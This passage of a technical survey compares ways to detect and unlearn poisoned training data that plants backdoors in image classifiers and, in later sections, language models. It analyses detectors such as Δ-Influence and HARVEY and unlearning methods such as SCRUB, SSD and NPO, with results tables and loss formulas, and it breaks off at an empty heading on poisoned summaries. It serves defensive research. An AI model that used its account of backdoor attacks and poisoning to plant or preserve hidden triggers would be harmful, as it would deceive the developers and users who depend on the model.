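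Assigning random labels exposes the poisons, and changing the images reduces the false positives. On CIFAR-10 with BadNets, changing only the labels caught 97.5% of the poisons but flagged about 12,200 images, a precision of 4.0%. Making both changes caught 99.1% and flagged about 2,800 images. Changing only the images missed 92% of the poisons that used the frequency trigger.

Li and colleagues tuned the thresholds of all their detectors on a small validation set, choosing the best balance between detection and false positives. This requires knowing which validation images are poisoned, which a developer facing an unfamiliar attack may not know.

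### What the detectors flag

The experiments used a ResNet-18 and three attacks: BadNets, the frequency trigger and Witches' Brew. Li and colleagues poisoned 500 of the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10. In CIFAR-100 they poisoned 125, except for BadNets, which needed 350 to work. They compared Δ-Influence with four other detectors:

- **Activation clustering** takes the outputs of the network's last hidden layer and divides the images of each class into two groups. If the groups are distinct, it flags the smaller one.
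- **Spectral signatures** uses the same outputs, finds the direction in which the images of a class vary most, and flags those that lie far along it.
- **Frequency detection** is the method of Zeng and colleagues, which looks for high-frequency traces.
- **EK-FAC** flags the training images with the highest influence on the unaltered test image.

The number of images each detector flagged follows from its recall and precision, since it equals recall times the number of poisons, divided by precision. For the frequency trigger on CIFAR-10, the results were:

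| Detector | Precision | Recall | Flagged images (approx.) | Clean images among them (approx.) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Δ-Influence | 13.3% | 100% | 3,800 | 3,300 |
| Frequency detection | 0.4% | 3.2% | 4,000 | 4,000 |
| EK-FAC | 2.9% | 100% | 17,200 | 16,700 |
| Activation clustering | 2.2% | 99.1% | 22,500 | 22,000 |
| Spectral signatures | 1.3% | 88.3% | 34,000 | 33,500 |

Spectral signatures caught 88% of the poisons but flagged 68% of the dataset. Their precision was only slightly better than the 1% expected from flagging images at random. Activation clustering flagged more than 40% of the images in every experiment, probably because it split almost every class into two groups of similar size and flagged the smaller. Frequency detection missed nearly all the poisons, as expected for a trigger that leaves no frequency traces.

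Across the six combinations of attack and dataset, Δ-Influence flagged between about 900 and 4,300 images, with a precision between 2.1% and 37.3%. Its precision was the highest in all but one combination, although Li and colleagues write that it was consistently the highest. The exception was Witches' Brew on CIFAR-10, where frequency detection had a precision of 10.2% and a recall of 93.6%, compared with 3.3% and 19.4% for Δ-Influence.

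Li and colleagues then retrained the model without the flagged images. They counted retraining as successful if the poison success rate was at most 5%. It succeeded in all six cases with Δ-Influence, and in three each with EK-FAC and activation clustering. A revised version of the study, published as *Delta-Influence* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026), compares Δ-Influence with five other detectors and again finds that it leads to the best unlearning.

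Influence functions can be more precise than this. Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022) noticed that many influence estimators underestimate the influence of training examples the model already predicts confidently, so they can miss poisons the model has learned well. After correcting for this, their detector often found every poison without flagging any clean examples. Li and colleagues did not include it in their comparison, so it is unclear how well it would work against their attacks.

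### Five algorithms on the same flagged sets

Li and colleagues used retraining, CF, SCRUB, SSD and BadT to unlearn the images that Δ-Influence flagged, following the code and training procedures that Goel and colleagues published in 2024.

| Algorithm | Removes the poison? | Effect on test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining | Yes | Little change |
| CF | Yes | Little change |
| SCRUB | Yes | Lower |
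| SSD | Yes | Lower |
| BadT | No | – |

Li and colleagues recommend retraining or CF for flagged sets of this kind. CF performed about as well as retraining and took less computation.

This ranking is nearly the reverse of the one Goel and colleagues found for backdoors using the same code. In their experiments, retraining and CF failed when the developer had flagged only some of the poisons, while SSD succeeded. The results differ because the flagged sets differ. For BadNets, Δ-Influence missed only about 5 of the 500 poisons on CIFAR-10 and 11 of the 350 on CIFAR-100, too few for a new model to learn the trigger. It also flagged about 2,300 clean images on CIFAR-10 and 570 on CIFAR-100, whereas Goel and colleagues flagged none. High recall with low precision favours the algorithms that only leave the flagged images out.

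In the Witches' Brew experiments, the flagged sets included about 2,800 clean images on CIFAR-10 and 3,600 on CIFAR-100. Models retrained without these images were 1.2 and 0.9 percentage points less accurate, respectively, than models retrained on all the clean images.

How much accuracy SCRUB lost is less clear. Li and colleagues write in one caption that SCRUB and SSD suffered "significant accuracy drops", but in another they describe SCRUB's losses on the same flagged sets as minor. They also attribute the losses to false negatives in the first caption and to false positives in the text. The text is almost certainly right, at least for the two trigger attacks, because Δ-Influence missed at most about 3% of the poisons in those attacks.

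### SCRUB with less precise detectors

Li and colleagues also ran SCRUB on the images flagged by the other detectors. With EK-FAC, activation clustering and spectral signatures, the resulting models were no better than randomly initialised ones. Most of them still passed the 5% test, because a model that can't classify images has also lost the backdoor. With frequency detection, the models still worked, but SCRUB did not remove the poison in any of the six cases. Δ-Influence was the only detector with which SCRUB removed every attack and left a useful model.

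The sizes of the flagged sets fit this pattern. The precision and recall figures imply that Δ-Influence and frequency detection never flagged more than about 6,000 images, and that the other three detectors always flagged more than about 7,500. SCRUB therefore seems to have left the model intact when up to about a tenth of the training data was flagged, and destroyed it somewhere above that. The exact limit probably depends on SCRUB's settings.

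Retraining can also lose accuracy when the flagged set is very large. After spectral signatures flags 34,000 images, only 16,000 remain to train on, though the new model still learns to classify images from them.

### Which Witches' Brew poisons matter

Δ-Influence found only 19.4% of the Witches' Brew poisons on CIFAR-10, yet retraining without the images it flagged ended the attack. Li and colleagues therefore tested what happened when they removed only the poisons it had missed:

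| Dataset | Removed before retraining | Poison success rate | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 97 flagged poisons and about 2,800 clean images | 0% | 91.03% |
| CIFAR-10 | The other 403 poisons | 100% | 92.23% |
| CIFAR-100 | 78 flagged poisons and about 3,600 clean images | 0% | 71.92% |
| CIFAR-100 | The other 47 poisons | 100% | 72.79% |

They concluded that only a few of the poisons are effective and that Δ-Influence finds those few. The CIFAR-10 result is more striking because the missed poisons outnumbered the flagged ones four to one.

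The attack still succeeded after the other 403 poisons were removed, so the 97 flagged poisons were enough for it to work. The experiment does not quite show that the other 403 were ineffective, because the model trained on them without the 97 was also trained without about 2,800 clean images. Δ-Influence had selected these images because they seemed to support the wrong prediction. The target image may lie close to the boundary between two classes, so removing these clean images could itself have corrected the prediction. Removing only the 97 poisons and keeping the clean images would have tested this.

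Each result also comes from only three runs, so a rate of 0% or 100% means that the attack failed or succeeded in all three.

### The disagreement over fine-tuning

Li and colleagues found that CF removes Witches' Brew, although they gave it only a fifth of the poisons on CIFAR-10. Pawelczyk and colleagues flagged every poison, yet found that fine-tuning did little or nothing. Both studies used a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, so neither the dataset nor the network type explains the conflict.

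The number of trained layers probably does not explain it either. The 2024 version of CF that Li and colleagues used updates all layers, as *Evaluating Backdoor Unlearning* (Aramandla, 2024) also notes. Pawelczyk and colleagues also updated all layers when fine-tuning.

The training budget differed more. Pawelczyk and colleagues allowed a tenth of the original training compute, while Goel and colleagues used a quarter of the original training steps. If Li and colleagues also used a quarter, their model had relatively more time to forget the poisons. The learning rate could matter as much as the number of steps, because a high rate moves the weights further from their poisoned values. Goel and colleagues otherwise repeated the original training procedure, which would include its higher learning rates.

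The false positives may also have helped. Li and colleagues fine-tuned without thousands of clean images that seemed to support the wrong prediction, while Pawelczyk and colleagues kept all the clean images in the retained set. If such images help keep the target in the wrong class, a flagged set with false positives could work better here than one containing exactly the poisons.

Pawelczyk and colleagues tested more cases, with about 30 target images compared with Li and colleagues' three runs per dataset. Developers should not rely on fine-tuning to remove Witches' Brew until someone tests it on the same poisoned models with both budgets and both kinds of flagged set.

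### More than one known error

A developer may know of several test images that trigger the backdoor. Li and colleagues compared detectors in this setting on Imagenette, with one, five and ten known images. EK-FAC averages a training example's influence over the known images. Δ-Influence runs its test for each known image and selects only the training examples that it flags consistently. Li and colleagues also applied this consistency rule to EK-FAC, which they call boosting. The table gives each detector's precision and the test accuracy after unlearning.

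| Known images | Detector | BadNets: precision | BadNets: accuracy | Frequency trigger: precision | Frequency trigger: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | EK-FAC | 22.1% | 68.7% | 10.5% | 72.4% |
| 1 | Δ-Influence | 49.0% | 79.7% | 25.8% | 75.4% |
| 5 | EK-FAC | 25.9% | 73.3% | 12.8% | 74.4% |
| 5 | EK-FAC, boosted | 34.2% | 75.4% | 21.8% | 74.0% |
| 5 | Δ-Influence | 66.7% | 80.0% | 27.5% | 76.6% |
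| 10 | EK-FAC | 26.6% | 75.8% | 12.9% | 74.1% |
| 10 | EK-FAC, boosted | 48.9% | 77.8% | 24.2% | 73.6% |
| 10 | Δ-Influence | 67.2% | 79.9% | 28.7% | 75.0% |

Recall was at least 97% in every row, and the poison success rate was never above 1.6%. The differences in accuracy therefore come mostly from false positives and chance.

More known images made every detector more precise. For BadNets, using five known images instead of one reduced Δ-Influence's false positives from about one per poison to one for every two poisons. With EK-FAC, which flagged more clean images, accuracy for BadNets rose by seven points when the number of known images increased from one to ten.

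The results only partly support Li and colleagues' conclusion that fewer false positives lead to higher accuracy. For BadNets, accuracy with Δ-Influence hardly changed, although precision rose from 49.0% to 67.2%. For the frequency trigger with ten known images, boosting nearly doubled the precision of EK-FAC but slightly lowered accuracy. Once a detector leaves enough clean images to train on, reducing false positives further seems to make little difference to the retrained model.

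The precision was higher than on CIFAR partly because a larger share of the images was poisoned. Li and colleagues report a share of 10%, but it was probably lower for the frequency trigger. If it had been 10%, EK-FAC with one known image would have flagged about 95% of the dataset, and a model trained on the remaining 5% would be very unlikely to reach 72.4% accuracy.

On Imagenette, retraining and CF again did well with the images flagged by Δ-Influence. CF was noticeably more accurate than retraining, though its poison success rate was slightly higher. CF keeps what the poisoned model learned from the flagged clean images, including useful features, while retraining never uses those images. That advantage may be larger on Imagenette, which has fewer images than CIFAR.

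### Flagged sets with a chosen share of clean images

The comparison by Li and colleagues uses detectors as they are, so the numbers of missed poisons and false positives both vary with the detector. Aramandla controlled these errors directly in experiments on CIFAR-10. The flagged set always had as many images as there were poisons in the data, so precision and recall were equal, but only 100%, 80%, 50% or 20% of the flagged images were real poisons. With 5,000 poisons in the data and a share of 80%, for example, the flagged set contained 4,000 poisons and 1,000 clean images.

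Aramandla tested four attacks: two that blend a faint pattern over the whole image, one that adds a semi-transparent patch, and one that hides a trigger in the image's frequencies. The algorithms included retraining, SSD and two based on gradient ascent. Anti-Backdoor Learning (ABL) fine-tunes the model and then performs ascent on the flagged images. Poisoned Sample Sensitivity (PSS) alternates between ascent on the flagged images and ordinary training on the rest, much like SCRUB. The table gives the poison success rate followed by the test accuracy, both averaged over the four attacks with 10% of the data poisoned.

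| Algorithm | 100% real poisons | 80% | 50% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | 7% / 84% | 72% / 85% | 94% / 83% | 97% / 81% |
| ABL | 2% / 91% | 3% / 81% | 2% / 79% | 51% / 90% |
| PSS | 3% / 89% | 97% / 88% | 98% / 88% | 98% / 89% |
| SSD | 9% / 87% | 13% / 88% | 54% / 90% | 55% / 90% |

Before unlearning, the averages were 99% and 89%. Retraining probably gave lower accuracy because the training run was shorter. Most of the unlearning algorithms ran for about 20 epochs, while the original training ran for 200.

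The collapse of PSS at 80% is more likely due to missed poisons than to clean images misidentified as poisons, the cause Aramandla gives. At 80%, 1,000 poisons remained in the retained set, and PSS trained on them in every round. Retraining, which does not use the falsely flagged images, failed at the same point. If these images had done much damage to PSS, its accuracy should also have fallen, but it stayed at about 88%.

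ABL ends with gradient ascent and does not train on the missed poisons afterwards, which may be why it still removed the attacks when half of the flagged images were clean. But the model's accuracy became erratic. With one of the blended patterns, it was 53.8% when 20% of the flagged images were clean, 76.0% at 50%, and 86.8% at 80%, so the number of false positives did not determine the damage. Aramandla also found that too many epochs of ascent can lower accuracy, so part of the damage may depend on when the algorithm stopped.

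With only 1% of the data poisoned, ABL was much less reliable. Its average poison success rate rose from 5% with a perfect flagged set to 64% when a fifth of the flagged images were clean. SSD's rate rose from 10% to 32%, and its results varied widely between attacks. It kept the rate below 8% against one blended pattern even when 80% of the flagged images were clean, but failed almost completely against the patch. Aramandla adjusted SSD's settings for each experiment and considers the need for tuning a serious drawback, because a developer does not know which attack was used.

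Potion relies on the assumption that all flagged images are poisons. In a master's thesis at California Polytechnic State University, *Investigating and Evaluating Poison Unlearning under Imperfect Detection*, Parikh (2025) tested Potion on standard image-classification datasets, using flagged sets that contained only some of the poisons and also some clean images. Parikh found that false positives can increase the damage to the model and make Potion less effective at removing the poison. Potion's strong results with a few correctly flagged poisons may therefore not hold when a detector does the flagging.

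### Separating the poisons before training

A developer who intends to retrain anyway can also search the whole dataset for poisons without starting from a known error. Zhao and Wressnegger (2025), in *Two Sides of the Same Coin*, propose a method for this called HARVEY. It relies on the observation that models usually learn a trigger more easily than they learn to recognise real objects. HARVEY makes use of this by deliberately training a model that knows the backdoor well and little else:

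1. Train a model on all the data for 20 epochs, then select the half of the examples whose labels it predicts with the most confidence. This half contains most of the poisons.
2. Train a new model on these suspects, and use gradient ascent on the other examples to make it forget them. Treat as suspects all examples whose labels the new model gives a probability above one half, and repeat with the most confidently predicted half of those.
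3. Use the model from the first round of step 2 to return clean images to the training set.
4. Train the final model on everything that is no longer suspect.

Step 3 is necessary because a model with a strong backdoor favours the attacker's class, so it also labels clean images of that class correctly. By the end of step 2, the suspects include most of these clean images. Zhao and Wressnegger found that training without them gave low accuracy. False positives can therefore harm even retraining if they make up most of a class.

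Zhao and Wressnegger poisoned 5,000 CIFAR-10 images with BadNets. With a ResNet-18, HARVEY found all of them at a precision of 55.7%, so it also removed about 4,000 clean images, almost 9% of the clean data. The final model's accuracy was 93.34%, less than half a percentage point below the 93.80% of a model trained on all the data. The poison success rate was 0.56%.

Missed poisons did far more damage in the same study. DBD, an earlier defence, always treats half of the data as suspect. Against an attack that blends a faint pattern into the images, it caught only 42% of the poisons. About 2,900 remained in the half it treated as clean, and the poison success rate after training was 99.9%. HARVEY caught every poison in this attack and reduced the rate to 0.58%.

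HARVEY's precision was much higher than that of Δ-Influence, which was 17.6% for BadNets on CIFAR-10, mostly because HARVEY was tested with more poisons. HARVEY flagged a larger share of the clean images, 8.8% compared with about 4.7% for Δ-Influence. With the same recall and false positive rate on a dataset with 500 poisons instead of 5,000, HARVEY's precision would be about 10%. Its recall might also be lower, because the method needs enough poisons to train a model that specialises in the backdoor.

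## Why false positives harm some algorithms more than others

Li and colleagues attribute SCRUB's accuracy losses to its gradient ascent step, which unlearns every flagged image, whether or not it is poisoned. They did not test this by varying only the number of false positives, so the explanation is based mainly on how the algorithms update the model. Those updates also explain why retraining and CF lose so little accuracy, and why false positives can make SSD either damage the model or leave the trigger in place.

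### The cost of leaving out a clean example

If a detector wrongly flags a photograph of a stop sign, retraining and CF leave it out of the training data. The retained set still contains other stop signs, and the model learns much the same from them. For the frequency trigger on CIFAR-10, Δ-Influence flagged about 3,300 clean images, which left 93% of the clean data to train on. False positives harm CF even less than retraining, because CF starts from weights already trained on the flagged images.

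False positives do more harm when the detector flags a large part of the data. When Li and colleagues used BadNets on Imagenette with one known error, EK-FAC flagged about 3,000 clean images, roughly a third of the total clean set, while Δ-Influence flagged about 900. Test accuracy after unlearning was 11 points lower with EK-FAC.

To a retrained model, a false positive is just another image it has never seen. Mavrothalassitis, Puigdemont and colleagues (2025), in *Ascent Fails to Forget*, make this precise for a flagged set $F$ drawn at random from the training data. If $\mathrm{Acc}_F$ is the retrained model's accuracy on $F$ and $\mathrm{Acc}_T$ its accuracy on ordinary new images, then

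$$P\bigl(|\mathrm{Acc}_T - \mathrm{Acc}_F| \ge \epsilon\bigr) \le 2\exp\bigl(-2|F|\epsilon^2\bigr)$$

For 3,300 images, the chance of a gap of three percentage points or more is at most about 0.5%. This bound is only a guide here, because detectors do not pick their false positives at random, but it suggests that a retrained model with 92% test accuracy would also classify about 92% of the false positives correctly. An algorithm that makes the model misclassify most of these images moves it away from the retrained model.

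### Ascent without a target

When a model is retrained without the flagged examples, its loss on each of them depends on the remaining data. Gradient ascent raises the loss on these examples without any information about what its final value should be. *Attribute-to-Delete* (Georgiev, Rinberg et al., 2024) calls this the missing targets problem.

In a hypothetical example, the developer has flagged a patched stop sign labeled "speed limit" and, by mistake, an ordinary stop sign labeled "stop". The poisoned model gives each image's label a probability of 99%.

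| Flagged image | Loss before unlearning | Loss after retraining | Loss if ascent raises both to 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patched stop sign, labelled "speed limit" | 0.01 (99%) | 4.6 (1%) | 4.6 (1%) |
| Ordinary stop sign, labelled "stop" | 0.01 (99%) | 0.05 (95%) | 4.6 (1%) |

Removing the poison should raise the loss on the patched sign by about 4.6, because a model trained without it would not learn to label that sign a speed-limit sign. Removing the clean photograph should raise its loss by only 0.04, since the model would still learn to recognise a stop sign from the other examples. If gradient ascent raises the loss to 4.6 on both images, it corrects the model's prediction for the patched sign but makes the model misclassify the clean photograph.

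Knowing the correct average loss would not help. If 13.3% of the flagged images are poisons, as with Δ-Influence on the frequency trigger, the average loss after retraining would be about 0.66. Ascent could reach that average by raising the loss on every flagged image to 0.66, which corresponds to a 52% probability for the image's old label. The model would still give every flagged image its old label, and the attack would still work.

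Ascent may even damage clean images before it weakens the trigger. It pushes on a label's score with strength $1-p$, where $p$ is the probability the model currently gives that label. Zhao and Wressnegger's detector relies on models learning a trigger more easily than real objects. If the model gives a poisoned image's label 99.9% and a slightly unusual stop sign's label 90%, the initial push on the stop sign is 100 times as strong.

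Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2024), in *Inexact Unlearning Needs More Careful Evaluations*, found that algorithms unlearn different examples at different rates. Georgiev and colleagues tracked individual images while SCRUB ran on CIFAR-10. For many flagged images, the model's outputs approached those of retrained models and then moved past them, at different times for different images. Both studies used unpoisoned training data.

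The damage spreads to test images because they depend on the same weights. For a small ascent step with learning rate $\eta$, the loss on a test set $T$ changes by approximately

$$\Delta L_T \approx \eta\,\bigl\langle \nabla L_F,\, \nabla L_T\bigr\rangle$$

If most of $F$ is clean images that resemble the test images, the two gradients will tend to point in similar directions, so ascent raises the test loss. In the extreme case, where $F$ is almost a random sample of the data, ascent is ordinary training in reverse.

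This process has no natural end, because the loss rises by another 2.3 every time a label's probability falls to a tenth. A fall from 1% to 0.01% doubles the loss from 4.6 to 9.2, although the model had already stopped predicting the label at 1%. These late steps still change the weights at almost full strength but correct nothing.

### What training on the retained set can repair

After its forgetting steps, SCRUB trains the model on the retained set. If ascent has weakened the model's ability to recognise stop signs, the retained stop signs have a higher loss, and training on them restores much of that ability. The model may also recover accuracy on the falsely flagged photographs, because they look like the retained ones.

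The repair depends on what the retained set contains. If the detector has flagged most night-time photographs of stop signs, the model has few examples left from which to relearn them. The next forgetting epoch also raises the loss on the same clean images again, so SCRUB alternates between raising the loss on these images and lowering it on similar ones in the retained set.

A larger flagged set can also mean more forgetting steps and fewer repair steps. With the batch sizes that Kurmanji and colleagues used to remove 100 images, flagging 3,800 of 50,000 images would give 238 forgetting steps and 722 repair steps per round. Flagging 17,200, as EK-FAC did for the frequency trigger, would give 1,075 forgetting steps and only 513 repair steps. This can't explain all the collapses that Li and colleagues observed with SCRUB, because they used the code of Goel and colleagues, whose SCRUB runs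 spent a fixed 200 of 1,000 steps on forgetting. A likelier cause in their runs is that about 97% of the images EK-FAC flagged were clean, so those 200 steps mostly reversed ordinary training.

The reason the later repair steps did not restore the models is less clear. Mavrothalassitis and colleagues constructed a small example in which ascent moves a model into a poor local minimum that fine-tuning cannot leave, and something similar may happen in a deep network. They also compared 100 unlearned ResNet-9 models with 100 retrained ones for each of several flagged sets from CIFAR-10. Most runs of ascent, with or without training on the retained set, either barely changed the model or severely damaged it. For one set, some runs with repair came closer to the retrained models without breaking the network, but removing 0.2% of the data took about a quarter of the compute needed for retraining.

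### Diluted importance values in SSD

SSD doesn't raise any loss, so it has no missing target. Its weakness is that it averages each weight's importance over the whole flagged set. If $q$ is the precision, and $I_P$ and $I_C$ are a weight's average importance for the flagged poisons and the flagged clean images, then

$$I_F = q\,I_P + (1-q)\,I_C$$

When Goel and colleagues flagged only backdoor poisons, a few weights mattered around 800 times as much to the flagged set as to the retained set. If one of these weights matters no more to falsely flagged images than to other clean images, its ratio falls to $0.133 \times 800 + 0.867 \times 1 \approx 107$ at Δ-Influence's precision of 13.3%, and to about 11 at spectral signatures' precision of 1.3%.

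This calculation compares the flagged set with clean retained data. *On the importance of multiple training seeds for evaluating machine unlearning* (2025) also defines SSD with the retained set in the denominator, but Foster and colleagues divide by the importance for the whole training set, which includes the poisons. If 1% of the training data is poisoned, the ratios for the same weight are much lower:

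| Flagged set | Precision | Ratio to clean data | Ratio to the whole training set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisons only | 100% | 800 | 89 |
| Δ-Influence, frequency trigger | 13.3% | 107 | 12 |
| Spectral signatures, frequency trigger | 1.3% | 11 | 1.3 |

Foster and colleagues mostly used a threshold of 10. The weight is well above this threshold when the flagged set is pure, but only just above it with Δ-Influence. Li and colleagues tried thresholds of 2, 10 and 50. When the weight is measured against the whole training set, a threshold of 50 would exclude it, and a threshold of 2 would include it along with many weights that the model needs.

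Some of those needed weights may also have high ratios. If almost all the false positives belong to one class that makes up a tenth of the data, a weight that matters only to that class has a ratio of nearly 9. That is close enough to the trigger weight's 12 that errors in the importance estimates could easily reverse their order.

The whole-dataset formula also limits every weight's ratio to $|D|/|F|$, because the flagged set is part of the training data. This limit is 100 when 500 of 50,000 images are flagged. It falls to about 1.5 with the 34,000 images that spectral signatures flagged, so SSD would leave the model unchanged even at a threshold of 2.

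Aramandla's experiments are consistent with dilution. As the share of real poisons in the flagged set fell from 100% to 50%, SSD increasingly failed to remove the backdoor, but test accuracy did not fall, so the false positives were not causing SSD to damage the model. The number of unflagged poisons also rose, which could also explain the failures, but Goel and colleagues had found that SSD can remove a backdoor with only a tenth of the poisons flagged.

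### A stopping rule that assumes poisons

This failure leads PTN, the threshold search in *Potion*, to damage the model. PTN keeps lowering SSD's threshold until the share of flagged images that still receive their dataset label is below 20% of its original value. When a poisoned image loses that label, the model has usually recovered, but when a false positive loses it, the model is now misclassifying a clean image.

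Suppose that precision is 13.3% and the model initially predicts the training label of every flagged image. After a perfect repair, it would still do so for the 86.7% of flagged images that are clean, so PTN would continue. To bring the model's accuracy on the flagged images below 20%, PTN would have to make it misclassify more than three quarters of the false positives, and probably many test images too.

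A perfect repair can satisfy the rule only if precision is at least 80%. On CIFAR-10 the requirement rises to about 89%, because a tenth of the poisons already carry their correct label. Δ-Influence's highest precision on CIFAR was 37.3%. Schoepf and colleagues' formula for PTN's starting point adds to the problem, because a larger flagged set makes the search begin at a lower threshold. This analysis agrees with Parikh's finding that false positives increase the damage from Potion.

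A developer could estimate the precision by checking a sample of the flagged images by hand, then raise the stopping point accordingly. At 13.3% precision, PTN should stop once about 87% or 88% of the flagged images keep their labels. The margin is narrow because the search could also reach this point by damaging the model on about a seventh of the clean images while the trigger still works.

### Evidence from a language model

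Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Confess What You Know*, measured what happens when gradient ascent pushes against text that it should have left alone. They worked with LLaMA-2-7B-Chat, a language model from Meta, and TOFU, a collection of questions and answers about 200 invented authors. For 20 of these authors, they divided some of the questions into three groups of five:

- questions that the model trained on and the developer flagged;
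- questions that the model trained on but the developer did not flag;
- questions that the developer flagged although the model had never seen them.

The retained set consisted of the questions about the other 180 authors. Kim and colleagues ran ascent once on the memorised questions alone and once with the never-seen questions added. The table shows the results after 60 steps. Answer overlap is the share of the correct answer that the model's answer reproduces in order.

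| Flagged questions | Probability of flagged, memorised answers | Probability of retained answers | Answer overlap on retained questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 99.5% | 99.5% | 99.1% |
| Memorised only | 31.2% | 65.8% | 64.0% |
| Memorised and never seen | 29.2% | 41.2% | 60.9% |

Adding the never-seen questions hardly improved forgetting, but it lowered the probability of the retained answers by another 24.6 percentage points, about 42% of the total fall in the second run. The never-seen questions' true share of the fall is probably larger, because the memorised questions had only half the weight in that run. Kim and colleagues also computed the product of gradients given above for each group. It was much larger for the never-seen questions throughout, and they conclude that the never-seen questions caused most of the damage. Answer overlap differed by only about three points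 between the two runs, so the additional damage to what the model wrote was small.

Kim and colleagues then examined three longer lists of questions, each built by prompting a model for facts in a different way. Ascent raised the loss on retained questions by 0.11 when 54% of the flagged facts were outside the original training set, by 0.31 when 68% were, and by 3.53 when 91% were. The lists also differed in other ways, so this share may not account for the whole increase.

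A false positive differs from these never-seen questions because the model did train on it. Its loss is usually close to zero at first, so ascent initially changes the model only slightly. The loss on unfamiliar text is high, so ascent changes the model strongly from the first step. False positives may therefore damage the model more slowly. In both cases, the retrained model's loss would be close to the current model's, so almost any ascent is too much. *LLM Unlearning on Noisy Forget Sets* (2025) studies a different kind of error, in which the developer flags the right text but has only a masked, rewritten or watermarked version of it.

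### Stopping earlier and limiting the push

A developer can set aside clean images and stop ascent as soon as accuracy on them falls. This prevents a collapse like those that Li and colleagues saw with SCRUB, but the trigger may still work. The developer can check by testing the model on a known triggered image. If the attack stops working only after clean accuracy has fallen, no stopping time will both remove the attack and preserve accuracy.

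Choosing a separate stopping point for each example is also difficult. Hayes and colleagues tried a simple version, and it did not improve privacy protection. Mavrothalassitis and colleagues show that in a logistic regression with related flagged and retained data, ascent combined with descent moves away from the retrained model from the first step for some flagged-set sizes, so in those cases it is better not to run it at all.

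*Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* (2026) uses a smaller learning rate for gradient ascent than for training on the retained set. This makes unlearning more stable, but it scales down the ascent updates for poisons and false positives by the same factor.

Another approach replaces the unlimited loss. *Negative Preference Optimization* (2024) introduced NPO, which REM uses to push against known poisons. For each flagged example, NPO minimises

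$$\frac{2}{\beta}\ln\!\left(1+\left(\frac{p_\theta(y\mid x)}{p_{\theta_0}(y\mid x)}\right)^{\beta}\right)$$

where $\theta_0$ are the weights before unlearning and $\beta$ is a setting. The expression cannot fall below zero, so there is a limit to what the algorithm can gain from one example. With $\beta = 1$, the push is as strong as in gradient ascent at the start and only 2% as strong once the label's probability has fallen from 99% to 1%. With $\beta = 0.1$, it is still 77% as strong.

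NPO's push weakens too late to protect a false positive. In the stop-sign example, the model's confidence on the clean image should stop falling at 95%, but at that point NPO with $\beta = 1$ still pushes 98% as hard as gradient ascent. A definite end point, which BadT has, is not enough either. With ten classes, BadT's random teacher pulls every flagged image towards a loss of about 2.3, which is too low for the poison and far too high for the clean image.

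Kim and colleagues' main experiments let us compare these remedies. They used either the exact facts the model had trained on or a list of facts, 91% of which it had not trained on. Each cell gives the probability of the answers to be forgotten, then the probability of the answers to be retained. Both were about 99% before unlearning.

| Algorithm | Exact facts flagged | 91% of flagged facts outside the training set |
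|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 30% / 33% | 54% / 53% |
| NPO | 32% / 35% | 56% / 45% |
| Ascent with training on retained data | 45% / 84% | 72% / 76% |

NPO protected the retained answers barely better than ascent did when both were given the exact facts to forget, and worse than ascent when both were given the inaccurate list. Training on retained data preserved far more of those answers in both cases, but with the inaccurate list it also preserved most of what the model was supposed to forget.

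### Weights and targets for individual examples

Kim and colleagues point out that low-confidence examples can produce large gradients even when the model has little left to forget. One response is to multiply each example's ascent step by the probability $p$ of its label. This lowers $p$ itself instead of its logarithm, so the loss again has a limit. The weighting would shrink the updates from text that the model has never learned. It would help less with false positives in an image classifier, because a well-trained network is often confident about both its clean training images and the poisons.

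A false positive differs from a poisoned example in that a model trained without it would still assign its label a high probability. A developer could train such a model to tell the two apart, but would then already have a retrained model and would not need gradient ascent.

Georgiev and colleagues try to predict that model's outputs without training it. Their algorithm, Datamodel Matching, works in three steps:

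1. Train many models on random parts of the data, and use them to estimate how much each training example $i$ changes the output for an image $x$. Call this estimate $\beta_i(x)$.
2. Subtract the estimated effects of the flagged examples from the original model's output $f_x(\theta_0)$, which gives the target

$$h(x) = f_x(\theta_0) - \sum_{i\in F}\beta_i(x)$$

3. Fine-tune the original model to match these targets on the flagged set and a sample of the retained set.

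Removing a few similar photographs barely changes the output for a clean stop sign, so its target stays close to the current output. When a test used the real outputs of retrained models as targets, fine-tuning came close to those models with less than 5% of the compute of retraining, and examples rarely overshot their targets. The predicted targets worked nearly as well. Step 1 takes the most compute, since Georgiev and colleagues trained between 1,000 and 40,000 models for their estimates. Faster estimates also worked, though less well.

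Poisons may be a hard case for this method. If 500 images carry a trigger and each random part contains half the data, nearly every model trains on about 250 of them. Goel and colleagues found that 100 are enough for the attack, so all these models would have the backdoor, and the estimated effect of any single poison could be close to zero. The sum of these estimates would then wrongly predict that the trigger still works after the developer removes all 500. If the developer misses enough poisons for the attack to survive retraining, the targets would preserve it too, because they imitate retraining.

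### Stricter flagging

A stricter detector flags fewer clean examples, but it may miss more poisons. The best threshold therefore depends on the algorithm. Retraining and CF benefit from a loose threshold, because a missed poison can do more harm than several false positives. A strict threshold is better for SSD, which can work with only a few of the poisons if the others share the same trigger.

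Using several known errors can improve precision without this trade-off, as in the Imagenette experiments. But this requires several test inputs affected by the same attack, and a developer facing Witches' Brew may not have them.

Another option is to check the flagged images by hand. In the BadNets experiment on CIFAR-10, 17.6% of the images that Δ-Influence flagged were poisons, so a person would have to inspect about 280 of them to confirm 50 poisons, compared with about 5,000 if they inspected random training images. Goel and colleagues removed a BadNets backdoor from CIFAR-10 with SSD after flagging 50 poisons. Inspection works here because most of the poisons visibly have the wrong label, but it would fail against Witches' Brew, whose poisons have correct labels.

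The developer could then treat the confirmed poisons and the remaining suspects differently. An algorithm such as SCRUB would actively unlearn only the confirmed poisons, and its repair steps would exclude every example the detector had flagged. A false positive among the suspects would do no more harm than it does in retraining, and the model could not relearn the trigger from a poison among them. Li and colleagues did not test this, since they gave each algorithm a single flagged set.

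## Experiments on language models

Most of the experiments so far used image classifiers. In the few with language models, Pawelczyk and colleagues trained GPT-2 to classify film reviews rather than write text, and Kim and colleagues removed facts that were not poisons. In *Detect, Unlearn, Restore*, Thota and Nilizadeh (2026) ran a detector on poisoned data for summarisation models and then used gradient ascent on the examples it flagged. Ascent removed most of the misbehaviour and barely affected the quality of the summaries, although it had often ruined image classifiers.

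### Poisoned summaries

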